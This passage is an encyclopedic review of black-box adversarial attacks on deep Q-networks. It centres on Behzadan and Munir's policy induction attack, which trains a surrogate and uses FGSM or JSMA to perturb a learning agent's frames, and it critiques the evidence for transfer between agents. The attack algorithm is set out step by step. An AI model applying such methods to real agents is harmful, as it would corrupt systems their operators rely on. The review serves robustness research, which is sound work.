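# Black-box adversarial attacks on deep Q-networks and the transfer of adversarial inputs between models

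## Deep Q-networks, adversarial inputs and black-box access

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. It chooses actions by estimating their value with a neural network, and the best-known DQNs play video games from the pixels on the screen. Deliberately altered inputs can mislead a DQN, as they can other neural networks, and a change too faint for a person to notice may make it choose a different action. Computing such a change normally requires the network's weights. An attacker without them (a black-box attacker) can train a second network, compute misleading inputs for that one, and feed them to the first in the hope that they transfer. Behzadan and Munir (2017) applied this method to DQNs in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, and researchers have since disagreed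 about how much it helps an attacker.

The agent under attack is the victim, and the network the attacker trains is the surrogate. Behzadan and Munir call the surrogate a "replica", and others call it a "substitute" or "proxy".

### How a DQN learns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment returns a reward $r$ (a single number) and a next state $s'$. In Behzadan and Munir's Pong setup, the state is what the screen shows, the actions are up, down and stand still, and the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 while the game goes on. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

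The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode, such as one game. While learning, an agent usually gives distant rewards less weight by multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. The Pong experiment uses $\gamma = 0.99$, so a point won a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point won now.

The Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. An agent that knew every Q-value could simply take the action with the highest one. True Q-values also fit together in a way that makes them learnable: the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the value of the best action in the next state. Q-learning turns this condition, the Bellman equation, into a rule for improving a guess. After each step the agent calculates

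$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and moves its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$. If the episode has ended, $y$ is just $r$.

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a convolutional neural network, the kind common in image recognition, to estimate Q-values from the screen. The network receives the last four frames because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Each frame is reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, so each input contains 28,224 numbers. The network outputs one Q-value for each available action, and the agent takes the action with the highest value, except for a share of random moves that let it explore. Mnih and colleagues lowered that share from 100% to 10% over the first million frames. With the same design and settings for every game, their method beat all earlier methods on six of seven Atari games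 and a human expert on three.

Training on experience in the order it arrives can fail badly, because successive frames are very similar and an agent that keeps moving left sees mostly the left side of its world. Mnih and colleagues instead used experience replay, in which the agent stores its transitions $(s, a, r, s')$ and trains on random batches of them.

A further trouble is that $y$ depends on the very weights that training keeps changing. The algorithm of 2013 had no separate copy of the network to steady it. Mnih's group added one in 2015, the target network, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes as identical to the main network except that it takes over the current weights only every so many steps and holds still in between. Writing $\theta$ for the current weights and $\theta^-$ for the frozen ones, the learning target becomes

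$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-)$$

and training shrinks the squared difference $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the same formula, with a slowly moving copy as an alternative to the periodic one.

An attacker can therefore change a DQN's training targets by altering its input frames. Image classifiers do not share this weakness because their labels exist before training starts, whereas a DQN computes its targets by passing $s'$ through its target network. Suppose the reward is 0 and the best Q-value in the next state is 0.5, so that $y$ is 0.495. If an attacker alters the next frame so that the target network outputs 0.8 instead, $y$ rises to 0.792 with no change to the reward. Such a training-time attack can change what the agent learns, whereas a test-time attack, which comes after the weights are fixed, can change the agent's actions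 only while the attack lasts.

### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is an observation altered slightly so that a network gives a different answer. Random noise rarely works, because its effects on the output mostly cancel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a deliberate change of the same size works much better. If a model's output is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average magnitude $m$, then raising each pixel that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowering each pixel that has a negative weight by $\varepsilon$ increases the output by $\varepsilon m n$. With as many inputs as a DQN (28,224), an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and a shift of only 0.001 per pixel, the output increases by about 2.8.

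A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves enough like one near any given input for the same trick to succeed. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, c)\right)$$

where $x$ is the original input, $c$ its correct label and $J$ the loss, a measure of how badly the network's output fits that label. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. FGSM keeps the direction, discards the magnitude and takes one step of size $\varepsilon$. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 made a simple classifier err on 99.9% of the images and a deeper network on 89.4%. Carlini and Wagner noted in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the method aims at speed and does not look for the smallest change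 that would work. Several smaller steps within the same limit do better.

FGSM needs a loss, and a DQN that simply takes its best action offers no useful one. Almost any sufficiently tiny change of the input leaves the chosen action as it was, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, got round this by converting the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax at temperature 1:

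$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}$$

The loss is then $J = -\log \pi(a^* \mid s)$, where $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value, which they assume to be the right one. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_s J = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, \nabla_s Q(s,b) - \nabla_s Q(s,a^*)$$

so a step along its sign lowers the preferred action's value relative to the weighted average of all the actions. The softmax serves only this calculation. The victim itself goes on taking its highest-valued action.

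The changes that a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ allows depend on how the attacker measures their size. Under the usual measure, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues tried values as low as 0.001, which is less than the 1/255 between neighbouring brightness levels in an 8-bit image, so saving the frame as an 8-bit image would erase a change that small. They also tried limiting the sum of all changes to $\varepsilon$ times the number of inputs. At 0.001, this lets the attacker turn about 28 of a DQN's 28,224 inputs from black to white. In one Pong frame, an attack under this kind of limit drew a false ball below the real one.

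Plain FGSM is untargeted: it drives the network away from its present answer and accepts whatever comes instead. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the new answer $t$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the corresponding form of FGSM, which steps down the loss for $t$:

$$x' = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, t)\right)$$

An untargeted attack on a game-playing agent may swap one good move for another that is nearly as good. Policy induction, which means making a learning agent follow a policy chosen by the attacker, requires a targeted attack because the agent must take a particular action in each state.

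*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes another way to make a network give a chosen output. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels. It calculates how each output would change if each pixel grew brighter. A pixel scores well if brightening it raises the chosen output and lowers the sum of the others. The algorithm alters the best-scoring pixels, recalculates, and repeats until the network gives the chosen output or the algorithm reaches its limit on altered pixels.

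Few single pixels both raise the chosen output and lower the rest, so in practice JSMA searches through pairs. In an example from the paper, one pixel raises the chosen output by 5 but also raises the rest by 0.1, and a second lowers the chosen output by 0.5 while lowering the rest by 6. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but the pair does, because together they raise the chosen output by 4.5 and lower the rest by 5.9. On handwritten digits, JSMA forced the chosen class 97% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. It takes more computation than FGSM.

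### The surrogate attack on classifiers

FGSM and JSMA both use gradients, which can't be computed without the model's weights. A way around this requirement came from research on image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a relatively large fraction of the adversarial inputs made for one network also fooled networks with different layers or starting weights, and even networks trained on entirely separate data. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended this finding to other kinds of model. Neural networks and logistic regression (a much simpler, linear method) could each serve as a substitute for every type of classifier in the study except decision trees.

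In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer to attack classifiers they could reach only over the internet. Their attacker submits an image and reads the returned label.

1. Collect a small set of suitable inputs. For digits, 150 test images served, or 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the type of input, such as a convolutional network for images.
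3. Submit the inputs to the victim, record its labels, and train the surrogate on them.
4. For each input, make a new one by taking a small step in the direction to which the surrogate's output for that label is most sensitive. This doubles the set and concentrates the queries where the victim's answers are likely to change.
5. Repeat the labelling, training and doubling for several rounds, then craft adversarial inputs on the surrogate and submit them.

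A digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the inputs crafted this way, and 78.72% when the attack started from the trackpad digits. The surrogates were less accurate than the victim, correctly classifying 81.20% and 67.00% of digits compared with its 94.97%. Classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial inputs, respectively, after only 800 queries.

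Later attacks were modelled on this 2016 work, but its figures slightly overstate how well the method works. Papernot and colleagues define transferability as the victim's error rate on all crafted inputs, including those that failed to fool the surrogate and those the victim would have got wrong anyway. A true transfer rate counts only inputs that fooled the surrogate. The perturbations were also large, since all three headline figures come from an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. Against a victim that the researchers trained themselves, inputs crafted on a surrogate succeeded 22.35% of the time at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5.

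With JSMA, too, an attacker who depends on transfer evidently has to perturb an input well beyond what is needed to fool the surrogate. The original algorithm stops as soon as it has fooled the surrogate. When Papernot and colleagues made it continue, average success against the victim rose from 14.70% with 7.14% of the pixels changed to 55.53% with 28.57% changed.

It is less clear how good the surrogate must be. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) describes an attacker with an independently trained model as relying somewhat on luck, and one who trains a model to mimic the victim as able to raise the success rate with more effort. Yet on traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues found that a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy produced inputs that transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42% accuracy. Both claims can hold, because a surrogate can match the victim's outputs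 more closely without predicting the true labels more accurately.

Defensive distillation stopped direct attacks by retraining the victim so that its gradients near the training points shrank, which left FGSM little gradient to use. The attacker's surrogate had not been distilled, and inputs crafted on it still fooled the victim. Training the victim on adversarial inputs gave mixed results. With training perturbations of 0.15 and attack perturbations of 0.3, inputs from the surrogate succeeded 38.54% of the time, compared with 10.12% for inputs from the victim's own gradients, even though the surrogate attack needs less access to the victim. With training perturbations of 0.3 and the same attack size, the surrogate's success rate fell to 1.31%.

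### What "black-box" means for an agent

White-box access means knowing the victim's architecture, weights and gradients. Anything less is usually called black-box, but that term covers very different levels of access. In their 2015 taxonomy of attacks on classifiers, Papernot and colleagues already distinguished an attacker who can submit inputs and read the outputs from one who can only collect input-output pairs as they occur. Probabilities also reveal more about a classifier than labels alone, which is why Papernot and colleagues discarded the probabilities that Amazon's service returned. Similarly, seeing a DQN's Q-values reveals more than seeing only its actions.

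An attacker may have more options against an agent than against a classifier. With access to the simulator in which the victim learned, it can train its own agents without querying the victim. It may also know the training algorithm or the reward function, or be able to observe the rewards. It may have a choice of what to attack, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as points of attack. In the Atari experiments of Huang and colleagues and the Pong experiment of Behzadan and Munir, the attackers change only the observations, but how much they know varies a good deal.

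| Attack | Environment or data | Training algorithm | Architecture | Use of the victim's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, image classifiers | a small set of sample inputs | unknown | unknown | label for any input submitted |
| Huang and colleagues, first variant | simulator | known, with its settings | known | none |
| Huang and colleagues, second variant | simulator | unknown | the same as the victim's in the experiments | none |
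| Behzadan and Munir | the victim's observations and its reward function | DQN, with an estimate of how often the target network updates | not known exactly | actions, as the victim learns |

In the first variant tested by Huang and colleagues, the attacker lacks little more than the agent's random starting weights and the experience that followed from them. In the second, the attacker does not know the algorithm either, but every agent in the experiments had the same network architecture, so this variant does not test an attacker who guesses the architecture wrongly. The attacker in Papernot and colleagues' work knows much less about the model and compensates by querying it, which may be impossible for someone who can only watch an agent play. A success rate from one of these settings is therefore weak evidence about another.

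Behzadan and Munir's attacker sees each state, action and reward as the victim learns, and it can alter the next observation before the victim receives it, but it cannot send the victim arbitrary inputs. They argue that the attacker needs less prior knowledge than the table suggests, because it could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an unknown reward function from behaviour, and could guess from image input that the victim uses a convolutional network.

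## How the Behzadan and Munir attack works

The attacker has its own policy, $\pi_{adv}$, and tries to make the victim follow it while the victim is still learning. Behzadan and Munir extend two hypotheses about image classifiers to DQNs. The first is that small changes to the input can make a DQN's value estimates wrong, and the second is that a change that misleads one DQN will also mislead another that approximates the same Q-function.

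### The threat model

The attacker starts with three pieces of information, all of which it needs to build a surrogate. The first is the type and format of the victim's input, which in the Pong setup is a stack of four greyscale frames of 80 by 80 pixels. The second is the reward function, because the surrogate has to learn from the same rewards. The third is an estimate of how often the victim copies its current weights to its target network, so that the surrogate can update its own target network at about the same rate.

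Once the attack is running, the attacker observes every transition and can alter any pixel of each new state within the limit $\varepsilon$. The attacker cannot change the victim's weights, architecture, learning method or reward, which in a video game is the score. For physical systems, Behzadan and Munir suggest altering the input by rearranging objects or shining a laser pointer on certain areas.

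To alter a state before the victim sees it, the attacker must predict the state, act faster than the victim samples its environment, or delay the victim's observations.

Behzadan and Munir's later survey, *The Faults in Our π*s* (2018), assumes that the same attacker knows the training algorithm and architecture and has complete access to the training environment. Knowing the architecture makes the attack easier than in the 2017 paper, which explicitly does not require exact knowledge of it. The 2017 attack already needed the environment, because the attacker begins by training its own agent, but the survey states this requirement more clearly.

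### Initialization

Before the victim starts to learn, the attacker first trains a DQN on a reward $r'$ it chooses, which produces the policy $\pi_{adv}$. In the Pong experiment $r'$ is the negative of the victim's reward, so $\pi_{adv}$ is a policy for losing as many games as possible. An attacker who wanted to crash a drone could reward collisions instead.

This step solves a problem that Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) describe in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. An attacker who only wants the victim's reward to be low must first learn which behaviour is worst, which is as hard as the victim's own learning problem. Behzadan and Munir's attacker does this in advance, through a full training run.

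The attacker then creates the surrogate, which consists of a main network $Q'$ and a target network $\hat{Q}'$. Its weights are random, so it is useless for crafting inputs at first. It learns during the attack, from the same stream of experience as the victim. In Papernot and colleagues' work on classifiers, the attacker trained the surrogate before attacking.

### Exploitation

The rest of the attack is a loop that runs once for every observation. Behzadan and Munir set it out as their Algorithm 1:

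1. The attacker observes the state $s_t$, the victim's action $a_t$, the reward $r_t$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$. If $s_{t+1}$ ends the episode, the attacker goes straight to step 6.
2. It looks up the action that its own policy would take next, $a'_{adv} = \pi_{adv}(s_{t+1})$.
3. It crafts a perturbation $\hat{\delta}_{t+1}$ that makes $a'_{adv}$ the highest-valued action according to the surrogate's target network, and adds the perturbation to $s_{t+1}$. This is a targeted attack, for which it can use FGSM or JSMA.
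4. It computes a learning target $y_t$ for the surrogate from the reward and the altered state.
5. It takes a gradient step that shrinks $(y_t - Q'(s_t, a_t; \theta'))^2$, where $\theta'$ stands for the weights of the surrogate's main network.
6. It reveals the altered state to the victim. A state that ends the episode goes through unchanged.
7. After every $c$ observations, it copies $\theta'$ into the surrogate's target network.

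The surrogate learns from the same data as the victim but isn't trained to imitate it. Papernot and colleagues' surrogate learned from the labels that the victim returned, but this one computes its learning targets with its own target network, and the victim's action only determines which of the surrogate's outputs the update adjusts. If the surrogate ends up resembling the victim, it is because both are approximating the same values, and random starting weights will keep them from matching exactly.

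The perturbation, which the attacker crafts on the surrogate's target network, also has to work on two of the victim's networks. The victim computes its learning targets with its target network and chooses its actions with its main network. These two networks are identical only just after a synchronization, so an altered frame can fool one network but not the other.

Algorithm 1 as printed contains some oddities, and anyone reimplementing the attack would have to resolve them. The most obvious is that step 4 omits the discount factor:

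$$y_t = r_t + \max_{b} \hat{Q}'(\tilde{s} + \hat{\delta}_{t+1},\, b)$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the altered next state from step 3 and $b$ runs over the possible actions. The victim's own learning target, which Behzadan and Munir give earlier in the paper, has $\gamma$ in front of the maximum. Taken literally, the surrogate would value a point a hundred steps away as highly as a point now, while the victim discounts it. The two networks would then be approximating different Q-functions, and the hypothesis about transfer covers only DQNs that approximate the same one. The omission is probably a misprint.

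The formula also adds the perturbation twice, because $\tilde{s}$ already contains it. A literal implementation would train the surrogate on frames with double the perturbation, which the victim never receives as input.

The treatment of final states could do more harm. Steps 2 to 5 run only if the episode continues, so the surrogate does not learn from an episode's last transition. If a Pong episode ends when the game is won or lost, every nonzero reward falls on a skipped transition, and the surrogate gets no information about which actions win. Behzadan and Munir describe the surrogate in their experiment as a second DQN training on the victim's observations, which suggests that it used the ordinary update, including the final step.

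*Mitigation of Policy Manipulation Attacks on Deep Q-Networks with Parameter-Space Noise* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) later changed the order of the loop, so that the attacker reveals the altered state before retraining the surrogate. The surrogate learns the same thing either way, but this order delays the victim less.

### One update worked through

Suppose the victim moves its paddle up in state $s_t$ and receives no reward. Its target network values the possible actions in the next state at 0.6 for UP, 0.2 for DOWN and 0.3 for STAY. The attacker's policy calls for DOWN, so the attacker alters the frame until the values read 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the learning target changes from

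$$y = 0 + 0.99 \times 0.6 = 0.594$$

to

$$y = 0 + 0.99 \times 0.7 = 0.693$$

The victim uses this number to revise $Q(s_t, \text{UP})$, the value of the action it has just taken. The size of the revision is easiest to see in an agent that keeps its Q-values in a table. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, write the rule for such an agent as

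$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\,Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha y$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the victim currently values UP in $s_t$ at 0.5, the unaltered frame raises that value to 0.509 and the altered frame raises it to 0.519. The attacker wanted DOWN, and the update has made the victim slightly fonder of UP.

The attacker needs DOWN to have the highest value in the altered frame, and can do this by raising DOWN's value or lowering the values of the other actions. The last row of the table shows a perturbation that mostly lowers the other values.

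| Next frame | UP | DOWN | STAY | Next action | $y$ | New value of UP in $s_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | UP | 0.594 | 0.509 |
| altered, DOWN raised | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | DOWN | 0.693 | 0.519 |
| altered, others lowered | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | DOWN | 0.248 | 0.475 |

Both altered frames force the same next action, but one raises the value of the previous action and the other lowers it. The crafting methods do not control which happens. For example, the softmax loss that Huang and colleagues used for FGSM depends only on the differences between Q-values, while the learning target depends on the highest Q-value itself.

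The effect on $y$ is the same as adding 0.099 to the reward, and such additions can accumulate. Zhang and colleagues proved that an attacker who shifts every reward by at most $\Delta$ can move a tabular agent's Q-values by as much as $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\Delta$ when $\gamma$ is 0.99. So the attack could badly distort the victim's estimates. Distorting them in favour of a particular policy is harder, because a bonus the victim receives regardless of its last action leaves the ranking of its actions largely unchanged.

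For comparison, Zhang and colleagues designed a reward attack that does favour a particular policy. The attacker raises the reward for its preferred action enough to put that action's value above the others, and lowers the reward for any other action enough to put its value below the preferred action's. Suppose a tabular victim again values UP at 0.5 and DOWN at 0.2 in $s_t$, takes UP, and would update UP's value to 0.509 without interference. To bring that value down to 0.2 in one update, the attacker must lower the reward by about 3.1, which is a large change in a game whose rewards run from −1 to 1. The attacker must also know the victim's Q-values and control the victim's reward, and Behzadan and Munir's attacker can do neither.

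### Whether the victim learns the attacker's policy

Behzadan and Munir argue that if the attacker can craft $s'_t$ and $s'_{t+1}$ so that the squared error $(y - Q(s_t, a'))^2$ is smallest for a chosen action $a'$, the victim's policy at that step moves towards $a'$ as the best action in $s_t$.

This does not follow from the update. A small error means that the victim's estimate for $a'$ is accurate, but that estimate may still be lower than the estimate for another action. Suppose the victim's estimates in $s_t$ are already 0.693 for DOWN and 0.9 for UP. With $y = 0.693$, the error for DOWN is zero, so the update changes nothing and UP still has the higher estimate. In addition, the victim computes the error only for the action it took.

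The attack could also teach the victim $\pi_{adv}$ less directly. The altered frame $s'_{t+1}$ is also the state in which the victim acts next. If the victim takes DOWN there, the update that follows revises the value of DOWN in that altered frame. As long as later altered frames keep the learning targets high, DOWN keeps its high value, so the victim appears to confirm the attacker's choice.

But the attacker can't alter the score. The victim eventually loses and receives −1, with no next-state value to offset it. Suppose that in the altered frame where DOWN is worth 0.7 and STAY 0.2, DOWN loses the game at once. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a tabular agent's value for DOWN falls to 0.53, then 0.38, 0.24 and 0.12. After four losses the victim prefers STAY in that frame, and the attacker has to craft a new perturbation. A neural network would not follow these numbers exactly, because every update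 changes shared weights, but the true reward would still tend to lower the value of DOWN.

How much of this reaches the unaltered states depends on the network. Behzadan and Munir restated the claim more carefully in their follow-up, *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger* (2017). They wrote that training skews the policy towards $a'$ in the altered state $s'_t$, which the network's learned features may be unable to distinguish from $s_t$ if the perturbation is small enough. Some carry-over is plausible, since the same weights process both states. But the argument contains a tension, because the network must treat the two states alike for the training to carry over, yet differently enough for the attack to change its action.

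Researchers disagree about how to classify this attack. Zhang and colleagues list it as a test-time attack, which does not fit because the victim keeps training throughout. Sun and colleagues count it as a poisoning attack, which corrupts training data, but object that it treats a DQN's actions like labels in supervised learning and ignores how each action affects later interactions. In their example, an attacker steers an agent towards the action with the lower immediate reward, but that action leads to a state with a much higher reward.

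Sun and colleagues' objection is partly unfair. Behzadan and Munir's attacker takes its actions from a policy trained on long-term reward, so it would not have that particular problem. But $\pi_{adv}$ is optimized only for the game. It does not account for how each altered frame will affect the victim's future estimates, or for what to do when the victim ignores a perturbation and ends up somewhere unexpected. Sun and colleagues are therefore right about the learning process, which a poisoning attack has to influence.

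*Execute Order 66* (2022), a study of data poisoning, describes an attack that targets the learned behaviour more directly. The attacker alters a small portion of the training observations so that the agent later misbehaves in one chosen state that it never encountered in training. The paper compares the result to a self-driving car that drives capably everywhere except on one particular road. The attacker optimizes the altered observations for their effect on the trained agent, which requires white-box access to the agent's parameters.

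Behzadan and Munir measured the victim's reward while altered frames were still arriving, so a low reward has at least three possible explanations. The victim may have learned the losing policy, $\pi_{adv}$. It may have learned nothing useful, because forced mistakes left it with few examples of good play. Or it may have learned a reasonable policy that the attacker overrides in each new frame. Only the first is policy induction in the strict sense, though an attacker who just wants the victim to lose may not care which of these happened. The decisive test would be to stop altering the frames and see whether the victim still follows $\pi_{adv}$.

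The attack's clearer effect is to force actions, but it takes time to do this reliably. A DQN begins by acting at random, and random actions don't depend on the altered frame. If the victim picks uniformly among three actions with probability $p$ and otherwise always takes the attacker's chosen action, it takes that action with probability $1 - p + p/3$. This is one in three at the start, when $p$ is 1, and about 93% once $p$ has fallen to 0.1. Behzadan and Munir acknowledge that the attack relies on this decline. While $p$ is high, altered frames can still corrupt the learning targets, but the surrogate has barely begun to learn and its perturbations are least reliable.

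Experience replay prolongs an altered frame's influence. The victim stores the frame in two transitions, as the next state of one and the current state of the other, and may train on either of them repeatedly. But by the time the victim samples the transition, its target network may have changed since the attacker crafted the frame, so a perturbation that would have raised $y$ at first may no longer do so.

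### The access the attack requires

The most demanding assumption is that the attacker alters every frame in time. The Pong game delivers 8 frames per second, which leaves 125 milliseconds to consult $\pi_{adv}$, craft a perturbation and pass the frame on. Behzadan and Munir controlled the game in their experiment and modified it to let the attacker change pixels, so they did not have to meet this time limit on an independent system. In the follow-up, they accept that an attacker is unlikely to perturb every observation in practice, and they alter each frame only with a certain probability. Their survey also reports other researchers' objection that constant perturbation may be easy to detect.

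A DQN's frame stacking makes the timing even stricter. In Mnih and colleagues' design, each state shares three of its four frames with the previous state. An attacker who wants to change all four, as Behzadan and Munir's does, must rewrite three frames that have already arrived. An attacker can do this by intercepting the finished stack before it enters the network. But one who alters the scene in front of a camera can change only the newest frame, and a laser pointer can't control individual pixels. The effective limit on such an attacker is much tighter than $\varepsilon$.

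The attacker must also observe the same inputs, actions and rewards as the victim. Someone filming a robot, for example, records the room from a different angle and without the robot's preprocessing, and may have to infer the robot's actions from its movements. If the reward is also hidden, it is hard to infer from the victim's behaviour, because inverse reinforcement learning usually relies on an agent that already acts well, and the victim acts at random early in training.

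Finally, the attacker needs an environment in which to train $\pi_{adv}$. It must play the game for about as long as any DQN needs to learn it, although, as Sun and colleagues note, it doesn't need to know the environment's dynamics, such as transition probabilities, in advance. For an Atari game, this takes some computing time. For a system such as an automated market maker, an example Sun and colleagues give, practising in the real environment could be prohibitively expensive, and an attacker without a good simulator would have to learn from whatever it can observe of the victim.

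## The case that transferred inputs are enough

The argument for relying on transfer is that an attacker does not need the victim's weights, because almost any agent that plays the same game well can serve as the surrogate. If so, secrecy does little to protect a DQN. The attacker needs a copy of the environment, some computing time and a way to alter the victim's observations, but does not have to query the victim and may not even need to know which algorithm trained it.

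Two studies from early 2017, by Behzadan and Munir in January and by Huang and colleagues in February, gave researchers reason to think that black-box attacks would work on reinforcement-learning agents. This had not been obvious, because a reinforcement-learning agent gathers its examples as it plays, whereas a classifier learns from a fixed set. Even the agent's random starting weights affect which states it encounters. Huang and colleagues pointed out that two agents trained for the same task could therefore differ a good deal, for example in the features they extract from the screen, and that these differences might make black-box attacks fail.

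### Transfer between two DQNs in Pong

Behzadan and Munir trained a DQN using Mnih and colleagues' design on their own version of Pong, against an opponent that followed simple rules. After about 1.5 million iterations, which took 16 hours on a rented machine, the DQN won 51% of the time. Two weeks of training brought it above 80%.

Their first experiment tested whether FGSM and JSMA work on DQNs at all, using white-box access. At regular intervals during training, they saved a copy of the victim's target network and randomly drew 100 pairs of consecutive states from its experience memory, so that every state in the test could occur in the game. For each pair, they tried to alter the second state so that the network would select a randomly chosen action instead of the one it currently rated highest.

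JSMA succeeded every time. FGSM's success rate, with a fixed perturbation limit, fell by about one percentage point for every 100,000 observations. At that rate, it would fall by about 15 points over a whole run of 1.5 million. Behzadan and Munir do not explain the decline. Perhaps training widens the gaps between the Q-values, so that a single step of fixed size closes fewer of them. This would affect JSMA less because it keeps altering pixels until the action changes.

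To test transfer, they trained another Q-network with a similar architecture on the same experience memory and gave it the altered states from the first experiment. More than 70% of the perturbations from both methods also affected this second network. Later researchers who cite the paper for transfer between DQNs are referring to this figure.

The 70% figure is hard to interpret because "affected" could mean that the second network took the action the attacker wanted, which policy induction requires, or only that its action changed. The difference is large in a game with three actions. If the altered frames made the second network pick among the three at random, its choice would differ from its original one about 67% of the time but match the attacker's only 33% of the time. A rate of just over 70% would therefore be impressive if it counted matches, but close to what random choice produces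 if it counted any change.

The two networks may also have disagreed about some of the unaltered states. Counting those disagreements would attribute existing differences to the attack. Papernot and colleagues' transfer figures for classifiers have the same weakness.

The paper gives no value for $\varepsilon$, which makes its result hard to compare with others. Papernot and colleagues' success rates rose steeply with $\varepsilon$, so a transfer rate reported without it could reflect either a good surrogate or a large $\varepsilon$. Behzadan and Munir also report no repeated training runs. With 100 observations at a checkpoint, a measured rate of 70% has a margin of error of about plus or minus nine points, even if the observations are independent, and that margin does not include variation between trained networks.

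A comparison with random noise would have helped most. The 70% figure would be strong evidence of transfer if random changes of the same size affected the second network 10% of the time, but very weak evidence if they affected it 60% of the time. Kos and Song (2017) made such a comparison in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* and found FGSM far more damaging than noise to an agent learning Pong, according to Behzadan and Munir's later survey. But the attacker in that experiment used the victim's own gradients, so the result does not show how much more effective a transferred perturbation is than noise.

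The shared experience memory is a more basic limitation, because the main reason to doubt transfer between reinforcement-learning agents is that each one learns from different experience. The two networks had different random starting weights, and the randomness of training would have made them differ further, but both learned from the same games. This setup matches Behzadan and Munir's own attack, in which the surrogate learns from the victim's stream of observations. It is much weaker evidence about an attacker who trains a surrogate without access to those observations. Their 2018 survey blurs this distinction by describing an attacker who trains its own DQN on the same environment, which would have been a harder test than the one in the original paper.

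### The policy induction test

In their last experiment, Behzadan and Munir ran the whole attack on a DQN that was just starting to learn. They used the losing policy as $\pi_{adv}$ and JSMA to craft the adversarial inputs.

The attacked DQN's reward quickly fell below that of an unattacked DQN, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. This is better evidence than the 70% figure that transferred inputs are enough, because the attack lowered the victim's reward even though the surrogate started with random weights and had to keep up with a changing victim.

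It is less certain what the victim learned. In their survey, Behzadan and Munir write that the attacker drove it to an "always-losing policy" in almost as many training steps as a DQN needs to reach its best play. The 2017 paper reports only rewards, not how often the victim took the attacker's chosen action, so readers cannot tell from its results whether the victim learned the attacker's policy or simply failed to learn. A month later, Huang and colleagues described the attack as meant to keep an agent from learning anything meaningful, which is a much more modest aim than teaching it a chosen policy.

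The speed of the fall gives some support to the modest reading, because a gap that opens while the attacker still has little control over individual actions more likely comes from corrupted learning than from the agent taking the actions the attacker chose. A third DQN, given random pixel changes of the same size, would have shown how much of the damage depended on the surrogate.

None of this matters much to an attacker who only wants the victim to fail. The attack worked, at least in one custom game. In January 2017, it was still unclear whether it would work on a victim that had learned from its own experience.

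### Transfer between independently trained agents

Huang and colleagues answered that question for agents that had finished learning. For each of four Atari games (Pong, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Chopper Command), they trained agents with DQN, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C). TRPO adjusts a policy directly, using whole episodes of play, and limits how far each update can move it. A3C runs many learners in parallel, 18 in this case, and trains a policy alongside an estimate of how good each state is. Unlike a DQN, agents trained with TRPO and A3C produce a probability for each action.

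For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights. From each set of five, they kept up to three that scored within 80% of the maximum over the last ten training iterations. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, had only one policy that qualified. Each result is the victim's undiscounted return, averaged over ten episodes.

They began with white-box attacks to see how much damage FGSM could do with full access. Besides the limits on each pixel's change ($\ell_\infty$) and on the sum of all the changes ($\ell_1$), they tried an $\ell_2$ limit, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under that limit the perturbation becomes

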